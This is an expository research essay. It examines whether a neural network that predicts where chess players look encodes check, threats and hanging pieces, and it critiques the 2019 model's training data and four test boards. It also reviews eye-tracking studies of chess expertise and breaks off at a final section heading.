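# Testing whether a model that predicts where chess players look encodes check, threats and hanging pieces

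## What the model predicts and what encoding a tactical concept would mean

A gaze model is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a map of where people are likely to look. Most work on photographs. Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues trained the main example for chess on recordings of players solving problems (*Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction*, 2019). Playing networks, by contrast, choose moves or evaluate positions, and researchers know much more about their internal workings.

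Suppose a gaze model predicts a map with a bright spot on a king that is in check. The map would look the same whether the network represents the check or responds only to the king, to any piece on that square, or to the square's position near the middle of the picture.

### From eye movements to a map

A person looking at a still picture rests their eyes on one spot for a moment (a fixation), then jumps to another (a saccade). *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (Kasneci, Maquiling and colleagues, 2024) gives 100 to 350 milliseconds as the typical length of a fixation. An eye tracker records gaze positions many times a second, and software then sorts them into fixations and saccades. One common rule counts the eye as resting while it moves more slowly than a threshold, often 30 to 50 degrees of visual angle per second. Researchers do not agree on what a fixation is. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues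 (2018) surveyed 124 of them in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* and got a wide variety of definitions, so a chess study should state its own.

To make a gaze map, researchers collect the fixations of many people on the same position, put a small smooth hill on each one, and average the hills. With $M$ fixations at the points $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the height of the map at a point $x$ is

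$$p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_j,\, h^2 I)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a round Gaussian (bell-shaped) hill centred on fixation $j$ and $h$ is its width. Many studies also give longer fixations more weight.

The width of the hill is a choice, and it matters on a chessboard because a wide hill spreads into neighbouring squares. One degree of visual angle is customary. *BubbleView* (2017) justifies it as roughly the size of the fovea, the small part of the retina with sharp vision, plus the tracker's error. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) considers the usual justifications heuristic. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses a quarter of a degree, and the worked example of Kasneci and colleagues uses two degrees, or 21 mm on a screen 60 cm away. At that distance, if the squares are 30 mm wide, a one-degree hill centred on a square keeps about 72%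 of its weight inside it. A two-degree hill keeps about 28%, which makes a look at a bishop hard to tell from a look at the pawn beside it.

Pooling also hides differences between players. An Elo rating estimates a chess player's strength from their results against other rated players, and a map averaged over players rated 1200 and 2100 may not describe either group well.

A convolutional network learns to produce such maps from examples. Its first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter gives a high value where the pixels match a simple pattern, such as an edge. Later layers slide filters over the results of earlier ones, so they can detect combinations of edges that form a crown, and then the whole king. This part of the network, the encoder, reduces the image to coarse grids of features. A decoder then enlarges the grids into a map the size of the original image. During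 training, a program computes the error between this map and the measured gaze map, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it.

Gaze recordings are scarce, so designers often start from an encoder already trained to recognise objects in photographs. DeepGaze IIE, a gaze model for photographs, is one example. According to *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026), its pretrained encoders stay frozen, a small readout network learns to turn their features into a map, and another term brightens the map's centre because people tend to look at the centre of a picture whatever it shows.

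This procedure does not include the rules of chess. The error falls whenever the predicted map gets closer to the human one, whether or not the network has learned any tactics, and a rule such as "brighten the pieces near the middle" is much easier to learn than tactics. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network needs several layers to relate a rook to a king at the opposite end of the board. For example, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that a pattern in the first layer of AlphaZero, DeepMind's playing network, traced diagonal moves, but only up to three squares.

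### Two maps with one name

Researchers use the term "saliency map" for both gaze maps and importance maps. An importance map shows how much each square or piece of the input affects a network's output. One way to compute it is to work backwards from the output, calculating how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the result.

The term "saliency map" can refer to a gaze map, which predicts where people look and can be tested with an eye tracker, or to an importance map, which explains what a network does and can't be tested that way. The shared name is partly historical. Agrawal and colleagues note that saliency maps began as internal stages in models of vision, and only later became predictions that researchers scored against fixations. *BubbleView* adds to the confusion by calling its gaze maps "importance maps".

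A gaze model can have both a gaze map and an importance map, and the two can highlight different squares. If a distant white rook checks the black king, the gaze map may be bright on the king. If the network is responding to the check, the importance map for that brightness should include the rook, since there would be no check without it. If all the importance is on the king's own square, the network is more likely to be responding to the king alone. Importance maps also need checking. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the network's learned weights.

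### Check, threat and hanging piece as labels

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. This definition is thin, but it lets a program label a hundred thousand positions without relying on anyone's opinion. Check, threat and hanging piece all fit this definition. In the examples below, letters name the columns from left to right as White sees them, and numbers name the rows, counting from White's side.

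A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks its square, and the player must deal with the attack at once. A program detects check by listing the squares that each enemy piece attacks, ending each line at the first piece in the way, and looking for the king's square in the list. For example, with a white king on g1, a white rook on e1, a black king on e8 and nothing between the rook and the black king, Black is in check. Adding a black bishop on e7 blocks the rook's attack and removes the check, even though the rook and the black king are on the same squares as before.

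A threat is a capture or other move that would win something next turn if the opponent did nothing. A program finds threats by passing the turn and searching for such a move. McGrath and colleagues label checkmate threats this way. For threats to win material, the program must also play out the recaptures. Suppose White has a king on h2, a rook on d4 and a pawn on e3, Black has a king on g8 and a bishop on b6, and it is White's move. If White did nothing, the bishop would take the rook and the pawn would take the bishop, so Black would win a rook (worth five points on the usual scale) for a bishop (worth three). Passing the turn doesn't work when the side to move is in check, because the opponent could then take the king, so those positions have to be left out of the threat set.

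A hanging piece is one that the enemy attacks and its own side does not defend. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) defines this as a piece that an enemy piece could capture next move and whose owner could not recapture on that square. With kings on g1 and g8, a white knight on e5 hangs to a black rook on e8. If White also has a pawn on d4, the knight is not hanging, because the pawn would recapture and Black would have given up a rook for a knight. The program should use legal moves rather than lines of attack, since a defender that is shielding its own king may be unable to recapture.

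A hanging piece is a special case of a threat, in which the winning move is to take something for free. Black also threatens the rook on d4, although a pawn defends it, so a threatened piece need not be hanging. The exception is a hanging piece whose capture allows checkmate elsewhere. A careful labeller would find such cases with a chess engine and discard them.

Whether a player can carry out a threat depends on whose turn it is. If Black is to move, the rook can take the knight on e5 immediately, but if White is to move, the knight can get away. A plain picture of the board looks the same in both cases, so a gaze model that receives only the picture cannot distinguish them. AlphaZero's input, by contrast, includes the side to move. Check avoids this problem because the rules forbid players to leave their own king under attack, so in a legal position a king in check always belongs to the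 side to move. This makes check the least ambiguous of the three concepts to test on a gaze model.

### Four claims

"The model encodes check" can mean at least four things, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The gaze map is bright on the pieces involved in the tactic | Comparison with measured gaze, or with a list of the squares involved |
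| Sensitivity | The gaze map changes when the tactic changes and all else stays fixed | Positions that differ only in the tactic |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can read the tactic from the network's activations | A trained classifier, with controls |
| Use | The prediction depends on that internal information | Changing the activations and observing the output |

Coverage can hold even if the model encodes no tactical concept, because tactics involve pieces and people look at pieces. One of the boards on which Le Louedec and colleagues tried their model shows little more than a king and the queen attacking it. On such a board, the rule "look at the pieces" picks out the right squares, and following it only requires telling a piece from an empty square. A map made from a simple rule like this is a baseline map. Coverage is informative only to the extent that the model does better than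 the baseline, and even then the model may only have learned that kings and queens attract more looks than pawns.

Testing sensitivity to a tactic requires positions that are alike except for the tactic. But nobody can add a check to a board without moving a piece, and the move alone might change the map. A two-by-two set of positions controls for this. The kings stay on g1 and e8, the white rook is on either d1 or e1, and a black bishop is on either e7 or f8. All four positions contain the same pieces, and only the one with the rook on e1 and the bishop on f8 is check. The researcher measures how much the predicted gaze on the black king changes when the rook moves from d1 to e1 with the bishop on f8, then subtracts the change caused by the same move with the bishop on e7. The difference is the interaction, which is zero for a model that just adds up a separate contribution from each piece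 on its square.

A clear interaction would be good evidence of what the model does, but weaker evidence of how it does it. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical inputs and outputs can compute them in very different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through brittle shortcuts. A gaze model might detect a rook facing a king along an open line but not respond to a knight giving check. Testing checks by every type of piece would expose that shortcut, but no finite set of positions can rule out every shortcut. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that a table of stored answers can reproduce any finite set of a network's results.

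A fact is decodable if a probe, which is a simple classifier, can read it from the network's activations, the numbers that its units take on for a given input. For a yes-or-no fact such as check, McGrath and colleagues compute $\sigma(w^{T}z + b)$, where $z$ is the list of activations in one layer, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from labelled positions, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new positions, the layer holds the fact in an easily readable form. The ease of reading matters because no layer can add information that the input lacks. Whether a king is in check follows from where the pieces stand, so a powerful enough classifier could work it out from the picture itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained their probes on the raw input and on a random target, to see what the network's own processing contributed.

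A network can also encode information it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes of language networks recovered one property of the data well above chance, even though that property was random noise unrelated to the task. A gaze model may be especially prone to this if its encoder was trained on photographs, because an encoder trained to recognise objects retains a lot of information about shape and position that the model may never use to predict gaze.

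To show that the model uses a concept it encodes, a researcher has to intervene. Ablation removes part of the computation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this for a single property, erasing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model performs its main task. Steering instead adds or amplifies a feature. With a gaze model, a researcher could take a position without a check, add the activation direction that a probe associates with check, and see whether the predicted gaze moves as it does in real checks. Barez and colleagues treat a consistent effect as evidence of causal influence, but caution that one intervention may disturb several features at once.

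There is a philosophical case for saying that a model encodes a concept only if it uses information about that concept. *Representation in large language models* sets out Harding's 2023 criteria for representation: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use this information for its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. *Use and usability* (2026) argues similarly that information in the brain that never reaches other parts of the system plays no role in behaviour and may not count as representation. The requirement about error is more disputed, and *Representation in large language models* rejects it. But it suggests a good experiment for chess, where we could find positions in which the probe wrongly detects a check and test whether the model predicts gaze as if the check were real.

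### When the concept leaves little trace

A model can fail the sensitivity test and still encode the concept. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero by reading off, at each layer, the move it would choose if processing stopped there. In many puzzles the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one, so judging by the final move alone would suggest that the network had missed the tactic. The researchers collected 8,648 such positions, and in 45.6% of them the winning line ended in checkmate. Probes and interventions showed that the network still represented the winning line and that this still affected its output. When the researchers steered against the late layers' preference for safe play, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the positions.

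A gaze model also passes its features through later layers, which could obscure a check in the same way. But its map could leave out a check and still be accurate, because it is trained to predict human gaze, and players may not look much more at a king when it is in check. They look at kings and queens anyway, and strong players can take in a relation between two pieces by looking at a point between them. If players' gaze hardly changes when a check appears, an accurate model's map will hardly change either, however well the network represents the check.

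## Examining the published model and its test on four constructed positions

Only one network that predicts gaze on chess positions seems to exist. Le Louedec and colleagues published it in 2019, when they knew of no other for chess or any board game, and none appears to have followed by December 2026.

In the nearest recent work, *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game*, Sukhorukov, Gostilovich and Phan (2026) recorded 30 people working on 15 puzzles and trained classifiers to predict from a player's gaze whether they would solve the puzzle. The best classifier, which used a separate set of features for each puzzle, was right 89% of the time. These classifiers don't predict gaze, so they can't show whether a gaze model would respond to a check. An older program, PERCEIVER, did generate eye movements. According to *Eye Movements*, a page of the Chess Programming Wiki, it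 imitated a master's gaze by following relations of attack and defence between pieces. Its programmers wrote those relations in by hand, so we know it used them, whereas we need an experiment to find out whether a trained network does.

### The network

The model by Le Louedec and colleagues takes a picture of a board as input. Its encoder is VGG16, a standard convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model takes features from three depths of the encoder, which gives three grids, from fine to coarse. A decoder enlarges each grid into a separate gaze map, and a final convolutional layer, the fusion layer, combines the three maps into one.

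The design follows Wang and Shen's earlier gaze model for photographs, which had a separate decoder for each depth. Le Louedec and colleagues replaced these with a single decoder that handles all three grids. They wanted the network to treat a relation between two pieces the same way whether the pieces are neighbours or at opposite ends of the board. The shared decoder uses one set of weights to turn features into brightness at every scale, but it can't recover a relation that the encoder missed.

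The encoder may well miss long-range attacks. In VGG16, the patch of the picture that affects a unit is 40 pixels wide at the end of the third block of layers, 92 at the end of the fourth and 196 at the end of the fifth. Le Louedec and colleagues do not give the size of their pictures, but if they are VGG16's usual 224 pixels wide, a chess square is 28 pixels wide and the patches span about 1.4, 3.3 and 7 squares. A unit centred on a king covers at most three and a half squares in each direction. The decoder's filters widen this somewhat, but a queen giving check from six or seven squares away is near or beyond the limit of what can affect the brightness on the king.

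For the training error, Le Louedec and colleagues chose binary cross-entropy. If $g$ is the brightness of a pixel in the target map and $f$ the brightness that the network predicts, both between 0 and 1, the error at that pixel is

$$-g\log f - (1-g)\log(1-f)$$

The loss is smallest when $f = g$. Training averages it over all pixels, and a king's square is only one sixty-fourth of the board. Suppose the king's square should have brightness 0.8 and the network predicts 0.5, while the other 63 squares should be at 0.1 and the network predicts 0.2. The small errors on those 63 squares together raise the loss by about twelve times as much as the large error on the king's square. So training would correct the general brightness of the map well before it corrected a single square whose brightness depends on a check.

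Le Louedec and colleagues trained five versions of this network, which differ only in their training data. They inspected two, V3 and V4, on the constructed positions. They trained V3 first on chess games and V4 first on photographs, then trained both on eye-tracking data from chess players.

### Eye-tracking of eleven mating problems

The recordings come from an earlier experiment by the same group, which Guntz, Balzarini and colleagues describe in *Multimodal Observation and Classification of People Engaged in Problem Solving* (2018). Chess club members sat at a touch screen with an eye tracker below it and played problems on Lichess, a chess website, against the engine Stockfish at its highest level. The problems consisted of two openings and eleven positions in which the player had to force checkmate within a stated number of moves, from one to six. Players had two to five minutes for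 each.

The two papers give different numbers of players. Le Louedec and colleagues report 30, while Guntz and colleagues started with 32 volunteers and dropped nine whose eye-tracking was poor, which leaves 23. Both papers give the same age range, mean age and Elo figures, so 23 is probably right.

Le Louedec and colleagues discarded the openings because players tend to play them from memory. A single player's gaze map was too sparse for the network to learn from, so they averaged all the players' maps for each problem. That left eleven pictures with one gaze map each. These averages combine players who looked at the problems quite differently. Guntz and colleagues found that their nine experts looked longer and more often than the fourteen intermediates at the piece that starts the solution and at the square it moves to.

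A network can learn very little about existing checks from these eleven maps. The solver is always the side to move, so none of the pictures can show the enemy king in check. The solver's own king could be in check, but the descriptions of the problems mention no such case. The network can learn where people look when they are about to attack a king. It can learn little about hanging pieces either, since a player told to force mate in two has good reason to ignore a free bishop.

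Le Louedec and colleagues also do not say whether they cut the recordings at the first move. Players made their moves on the screen, so the board changed during each recording. If the recordings were kept whole, the map for a mate in six includes looks at later positions, some with a king in check, but is paired with a picture of the starting position.

Eleven examples are far too few to train a network, so Le Louedec and colleagues made more from them. They cut each board and its map into windows of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 squares, which by their count gave 150 times as many examples. They doubled the set by turning white pieces black and vice versa, and doubled it again by turning the board round to the other player's side. The total is 6,600, which is exactly 11 × 150 × 2 × 2, so nearly all of the examples, and perhaps all of them, must be windows rather than whole boards.

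Cropping can remove the piece that made players look at a square while keeping the record that they looked there. For example, a white rook on a1 might threaten mate on a8 against a black king on g8 behind its own pawns. Players look at the king because of the rook, but the two are six columns apart and the widest crop covers five, so no crop contains both. The network gets a picture of a king and some pawns, with a bright spot on the king and no attacker. It can most easily reduce its error on such a picture by brightening kings in general. Cropping does help with our question in one way, because it hides where on the board a piece stands and so makes it harder for the network to learn to brighten the middle of the board.

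Turning the board round can make pawn attacks ambiguous. A pawn captures diagonally forward, which is up the picture for the side sitting at the bottom and down the picture for the other side. The other pieces usually show which side is which on a whole board, but often not in a crop of nine squares. A black pawn diagonally above a white bishop is attacking the bishop if White sits at the bottom, and is heading away from it if Black does. Because the crops include boards seen from both sides, a network can't reliably learn from them when a pawn attacks a piece. One of the four constructed positions tests this kind of attack.

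Each version also went through its training data 2,000 times, and there were too few chess problems to set some aside for deciding when to stop training. Under those conditions, a network can memorise a lot about eleven boards.

### Game data with rule-made labels

To get more examples, Le Louedec and colleagues turned to games that Lichess publishes. From about two thousand of them they drew a little over 120,000 board pictures. Nobody's eyes were tracked during these games, so a program made up the gaze maps from the moves, using three rules:

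- The square that the moving piece leaves and the square where it lands are bright.
- The squares it passes over are grey, on the assumption that players quickly check the path.
- If the move gives check, the enemy king is bright as well.

V3's first stage of training was therefore close to move prediction. None of the three rules covers hanging pieces. A hanging piece gets a bright label only if the opponent takes it, which makes its square the landing square, or if its owner moves it to safety.

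Such labels could still teach tactics, because players often take free pieces and a network that recognised them would predict the labels better. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image model that plays chess from only a picture of the board, marking the square a piece should leave and the square it should go to. The model learned enough to find a sacrifice of two queens in one puzzle, predicting each move separately from the current picture. But its training examples showed the best moves, while Le Louedec and colleagues' labels show whatever moves the players made in two thousand online games. They also note that most of their positions are openings, many of them nearly the same.

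The rule for check brightens the king's square one move early. Suppose White has a rook on a1 and Black's king on e8 is the only piece on the e-column. White plays the rook to e1, giving check. The label for the picture before this move is bright on a1, e1 and e8 and grey in between. In the next picture the king is in check, and the label depends on Black's reply. If the king moves to f7, e8 is bright because the moving piece started there. If Black instead blocks the rook with a bishop on e7, the squares where the bishop started and landed are bright, and the king's square gets no brightness even though the king is in check.

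The labels still contain a faint signal about existing checks. Kings seldom move in the opening and have to move more often when they are in check, so a checked king's square is more likely to be bright than an unchecked one's. Le Louedec and colleagues judged the signal weak. They list two biases in the game data: kings are dim even in positions where they are in danger, and pawns are marked the most because they move the most.

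Knowing whose turn it is would help a network a great deal in predicting these labels, but the pictures don't appear to contain that information. The program drew each position from both White's and Black's side, so the colour at the bottom doesn't show who is to move, and Le Louedec and colleagues describe no other marker. The network therefore has to spread its brightness over both sides' likely moves, except when a king is in check, because the checked side must be the one to move. A network that detected check could rule out every move by the other side, and every move by the checked side that leaves its king under attack. This would greatly reduce its error on those pictures, so if V3 had learned to detect check, we would expect to notice it there.

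### Photographs

V4 was first trained on CAT2000, a collection of photographs with gaze maps averaged from the eye movements of 120 people. A network can learn from photographs that people tend to look at the centre and at compact objects that stand out from their background, which on a chessboard are the pieces. V4 could learn about chess only from the eleven mating problems.

V3 and V4 differ only in this first stage, so any consistent difference between their maps should come from it. Le Louedec and colleagues computed several scores for how well the maps agreed with measured gaze, and V4 did somewhat better on some and somewhat worse on others.

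### The four boards

Le Louedec and colleagues first compared both versions' maps with measured gaze on two mating problems held out of training, the only place where they made this comparison. On one problem, V4's map was bright on both kings, the rooks and a bishop, as the players' map was, while V3's was weaker on a rook and the bishop at the right of the board. On the other problem, both versions' maps were bright on the white king, a rook, the white queen, and the black queen and rook that deliver the mate. The maps cover the pieces that matter, but in a mating problem those are also the most powerful pieces on the board, so a rule that brightened kings, queens and rooks would do well on both problems.

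They then built four new positions in Lichess's board editor, wrote down where they expected people to look, and compared the maps with these expectations by eye.

| Position | Expected | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White queen checks the black king along a column | Both pieces and the line between them | Close to this, with extra patches on the left | Less on the line, with extra patches on the right |
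| Black knight checks the white king, which has to move | White's king, queen and rooks, and the knight; without knowledge of check, the queen's diagonal and the rooks' columns | All the pieces, and a square from which the queen could give check; not the rooks' columns | A rook's move up the board and, more strongly, the knight |
| Opening in which a black pawn on c6 attacks a white bishop on b5 | The bishop moves back or to the left | The area around Black's king and queen, reaching as far as the bishop | The bottom right corner, where White castles; not the bishop |
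| White knight can take a pawn, which the queen defends, or the queen itself | All three pieces and the space between them | Knight and queen brightest | Knight and queen, less focused, with patches all over the board |

The results on the board with the queen's check are what we would expect if V3 had learned how queens move but nothing about check. The caption describes the position as having only one king and the opposing queen, so the rule "look at the pieces" would do just as well as V3 on those two squares. That rule would not explain V3's result on the line between them, but the training labels could. V3 was trained on about 120,000 labels in which a bright square, a grey path and another bright square marked a move, and a queen with an open column ahead and a piece at the end of it looks just like one of those. V4 was trained without path labels, and its map is weaker on the line.

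The knight's check is the most informative of the four positions. According to Le Louedec and colleagues, the only legal reply is a king move. White is in check, so there is no doubt that it is White's turn. Yet V3's map is bright on a square from which White's queen could attack the black king, and V4's map suggests pushing a rook up the board. Both moves are illegal. Lichess doesn't allow a player to ignore a check, so none of the game labels that V3 learned from can have shown such a move. If V3 had learned the rule from those labels, its map should have been dark on the square where the queen would land.

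This result is not clearly a failure. A human player might well glance at the attacking moves too, especially a weaker player who hasn't yet noticed the knight. V3's later training on mating problems, where the goal is to attack the enemy king, may also have covered up something it had learned from the games. The maps do include the right pieces, and V4's is brighter on the knight than on the rook's move. We'd expect this if the model had detected the attacker, but also if it brightens a lone knight for some other reason, and we can't tell which from a single board.

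The bishop on b5 is under threat whether or not White defends it, because it is worth more than the pawn attacking it. V4's map does not highlight the bishop at all, but is bright in the bottom right corner. Le Louedec and colleagues call this corner the castling area, which implies that the map shows a plan to castle. They also note that V4 tends to produce bright areas around the edges of the board, which is a simpler explanation for the bright corner.

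V3's map covers the bishop, but as part of a larger bright area around Black's king and queen. Le Louedec and colleagues explain this by noting that the king had been in check the move before. But a single picture doesn't record the previous move. If the black king is still on e8, the picture shows a bishop and a king on the same diagonal with a pawn between them. V3 may have responded to the bishop's line towards the king and ignored the pawn that blocks it, in which case the map reflects a check that no longer exists. This position, or one very like it, may also have been in V3's training data. A bishop check on b5 that Black answers with a pawn to c6 is common in openings, and in many games the bishop then retreats, which puts a bright label on b5, so V3 could have learned to highlight that square from frequency alone.

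The board with the knight's choice provides the best evidence in the model's favour. Le Louedec and colleagues say that the knight can take the queen and then take the pawn on the next move. The knight therefore survives the first capture, which makes the queen a hanging piece, while the pawn has a defender. V3's map is brighter on the queen than on the pawn, as expected if the network can tell free pieces from defended ones. A habit of brightening pawns, the pieces that the game labels mark most, would not produce this result. But a queen and a pawn differ in more than whether they are defended. Both versions would have learned from the mating problems that queens attract a lot of looks, and V4's map is also brighter on the queen, even though V4 was trained without game labels. A knight and a piece it can take also form the standard picture of a capture, with one bright square where the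 move starts and another where it ends.

### Judging the test

Le Louedec and colleagues tested only one version of each board. They did not take the knight off its checking square, or put a defender behind the queen, and compare the maps, so we can't tell which parts of a map are due to the tactic and which would have been there anyway. They also didn't measure anyone's gaze on these boards. "Expected" in the table means what the four of them thought a player would look at. Their guess could be wrong, so a map that disagrees with it might still predict real gaze well.

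They didn't measure the maps either. "Close to this" and "less focused" describe how a picture looks, and another reader might describe it differently. They could easily have added up the predicted brightness on each square and reported, for example, that the white king had 12% of the total and the knight 9%. Readers could then at least have checked whether the bishop on b5 was brighter than White's other pieces.

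The expectations are loose. The knight's check has two sets of expectations, one for a network that has learned the rule about check and one for a network that hasn't. Together they include every white piece that Le Louedec and colleagues mention, the black knight, a diagonal and two columns, so it's hard to think of a map with bright pieces that would have contradicted both. V3's map was bright on all the pieces, which fits the first set but doesn't show that the network had learned anything about check. A better expectation would have named squares that should be dark, such as the one from which the queen could give an illegal check.

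None of this makes it a bad paper, since Le Louedec and colleagues set out to show that a network could predict chess players' gaze at all with very little data. They use the four boards to suggest what such networks might do, and they interpret the results fairly modestly. They write that the pieces and their relationships "influence the model prediction as it would do for a chess player", and that the network seems to recognise more pieces and relations when it learns from games first. They do not claim that it detects check or a hanging piece.

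The boards do not fully support the first part of that reading, because they never changed a relationship while keeping the same pieces. The claim about games is better supported, because V3 and V4 make a fair comparison. V3's maps have smaller bright areas that sit on pieces, and more brightness on the line between the queen and the king, than V4's. Le Louedec and colleagues acknowledge that the small areas follow directly from how they made the game labels. The brightness on the line also follows from how the labels were made, so it is doubtful that V3 recognises relations beyond knowing where pieces can move.

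They also say that the recordings contain too few positions for the network to generalise well, that V4 struggled with new positions, and that their labelling rules were partly subjective. They suggest recording players over whole games, training separate networks for beginners, intermediates and experts, and choosing the positions for the game data more carefully so that openings no longer dominate.

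Somewhat more data than the eleven problems has since become available. *A Role of Peripheral Vision in Chess?* (de Winter, Koelmans and colleagues, 2023) used 30 positions, and its data is online under a licence that permits reuse. The experiment changed the display depending on where the player was looking, so only recordings in which the whole board stayed visible would be suitable for training an ordinary gaze model. Thirty positions are still few for training, but they could be more useful as a test set for the 2019 network, provided that some contain a check or a threatened piece.

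## Finding out where chess players look when there is a check or a threat

A gaze model is trained on where people look, so we should expect its predictions to change when there is a check only if players' gaze does. Psychologists have recorded chess players' eye movements since the 1960s, mostly to find out what makes strong players strong. They have shown that experts and beginners look at different places when there is a tactic on the board. We know much less about how one player's gaze changes when the only difference in the position is a new check or threat.

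### Checks on small boards

Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) studied checks on a board of only nine squares in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*. A black king stood in one of the top corners, with one or two white pieces (rooks, queens or knights) that might be attacking it. Every trial began with the player looking at the centre square, which was always empty. Each player judged 384 times whether the king was in check. Ten players were experts with an average rating of 2117, ten were intermediates averaging 1226, and twenty were novices who had hardly ever played.

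| | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 861 ms | 1,087 ms | 1,207 ms |
| Wrong answers | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Trials with no eye movement | 15.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Average eye movement, when there was one | 2.98° | 3.43° | 3.62° |

In about one trial in six, experts answered without looking away from the empty centre square. When they moved their eyes, they made fewer fixations than the other players, and a smaller share of those fixations landed on pieces. Reingold and colleagues conclude that experts can perceive the relation between two pieces without looking directly at either.

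In half of the trials, letters such as K and R replaced the usual chess symbols. Experts and intermediates made more fixations with letters than with symbols, and more of those fixations landed on pieces, although the chess task was the same. Novices made about as many fixations with letters as with symbols. So how experts look at the board depends on familiar shapes, and a gaze map recorded with one style of piece may not apply to another.

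Reingold and colleagues used the same layouts for boards with and without a check, but pooled the two in their analysis, so their results don't show whether the check itself changed where anyone looked. They also report how many fixations landed on pieces, but not how many of the others landed between the king and its attacker.

A companion experiment suggests that experts notice checks even when they should ignore them. As Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009) describe, players saw a 5 by 5 section of a board with two potential attackers and had to say whether the marked one was checking the king. According to Reingold and Sheridan's summary in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (2023), the mark helped novices ignore the other attacker, but it did not help experts. Experts also had trouble when only the unmarked piece was giving check. This resembles the Stroop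 effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The result concerns players' answers, not their gaze, but players who register a check automatically have less reason to look straight at the checking piece.

Reingold and Sheridan also ran their own experiment, which comes closer to measuring how a check affects gaze. They showed 18 experts and 24 novices six 4-by-4 boards at once and asked them to find the one with a double check, where two pieces attack the king at the same time. Two of the other boards had a single check and three had none. The pieces were visible only on the board the player was looking at. Players' first visit to a board was shortest if it had no check, longer if it had a single check, and longest if it had a double check. The length of experts' first fixation on a board also varied with the number of checks, more so when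 the pieces were shown as symbols than as letters. A gaze map that counts fixations without weighting them by duration would miss an effect like this.

The task alone could produce that order, though, because a player can rule out a board after finding just one attacker that is not giving check. A player who examined the attackers one at a time in random order would examine one on a board with no check, an average of one and a half on a board with a single check, and two on a board with a double check. The extra time may therefore come from searching rather than from checks attracting the eye.

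Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011), in *It Takes Two*, used four 3 by 3 boards. Each had a white king in the top left corner and a black rook or knight in either the top right corner or the middle of the bottom row. The rook gives check only from the corner and the knight only from the bottom row, so neither the type of piece nor its square alone reveals whether there is a check. Comparing gaze on the two boards with a check and the two without would isolate the effect of the check, but the published averages combine all four.

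Bilalić and colleagues found that experts put a smaller share of their fixations on the king and its possible attacker than novices did, and looked mostly at the centre of the board. The experts did the same when they only had to say whether the black piece was a rook or a knight, so looking at the centre does not show that a player has seen a check.

This comparison includes only four experts and seven novices, because technical problems spoiled the other recordings. The groups differed significantly in the check task and not in a control task with geometric shapes, but the difference between those two results was not significant (p = 0.11). The measure may also exaggerate the gap. Each trial began with a cross in the centre, and if the count includes the fixation there, players who look at one piece before answering have half of their fixations on pieces, and those who look at both have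 two thirds. Reingold and colleagues left out that first fixation and still found that experts looked at pieces less.

### Counting threats and counting pieces

Every piece on these small boards might matter, so players had nothing to ignore. On a full board, researchers can also see which pieces a player chooses to look at. In *Expertise modulates the neural basis of context dependent recognition of objects* (Bilalić, Turella and colleagues, 2012), players counted the threats that Black's pieces made against White's. *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception* (Rennig, Bilalić and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. Eight experts, with an average rating of 2108, and fifteen novices saw boards with 15 to 18 pieces and had to say whether there were exactly four threats. Half of the boards came from masters' games, and the other half had pieces on random squares.

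Sheridan and Reingold (2014) report in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* that experts put a larger share of their fixations on the pieces that formed the threats than novices did. The difference appeared within the first three seconds.

In this task, players counted "threats", meaning every way Black could take a white piece, even captures that would lose a queen for a pawn. The count includes both hanging and defended pieces, so we can't tell from the result whether players look more at a piece that is free to take. Researchers could find out by sorting the fixations by whether the attacked piece had a defender.

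The same players did a control task in which they judged whether there were exactly 15 pieces on the board, which requires telling a piece from an empty square but no knowledge of chess. In a third task, they judged whether there were exactly four knights and bishops. *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition* (Bilalić, Langner and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of these two tasks, with usable gaze recordings from five experts and six novices. Experts took about half as long as novices to count the knights and bishops, and their fixations fell nearer to those pieces. When players counted all the pieces, the two groups did not differ significantly in speed or gaze. The experts' advantage was therefore specific to chess and did not come from generally faster eyes or hands.

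Experts' first eye movement already brought their gaze closer to a knight or a bishop on boards from masters' games, but not on random boards. Experts seem to know where these pieces usually stand and use this to decide where to look next. A gaze model could learn the same habit from real games without representing attacks.

Experts look at the relevant pieces less than novices do on small boards, but more on full ones. The knight-and-bishop task shows how both can be true. The experts' fixations were nearer than the novices' to the pieces they had to count, but farther from the nearest piece of any kind. The experts looked at the right part of the board and did not need to look straight at each piece.

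### One bishop changed to a knight

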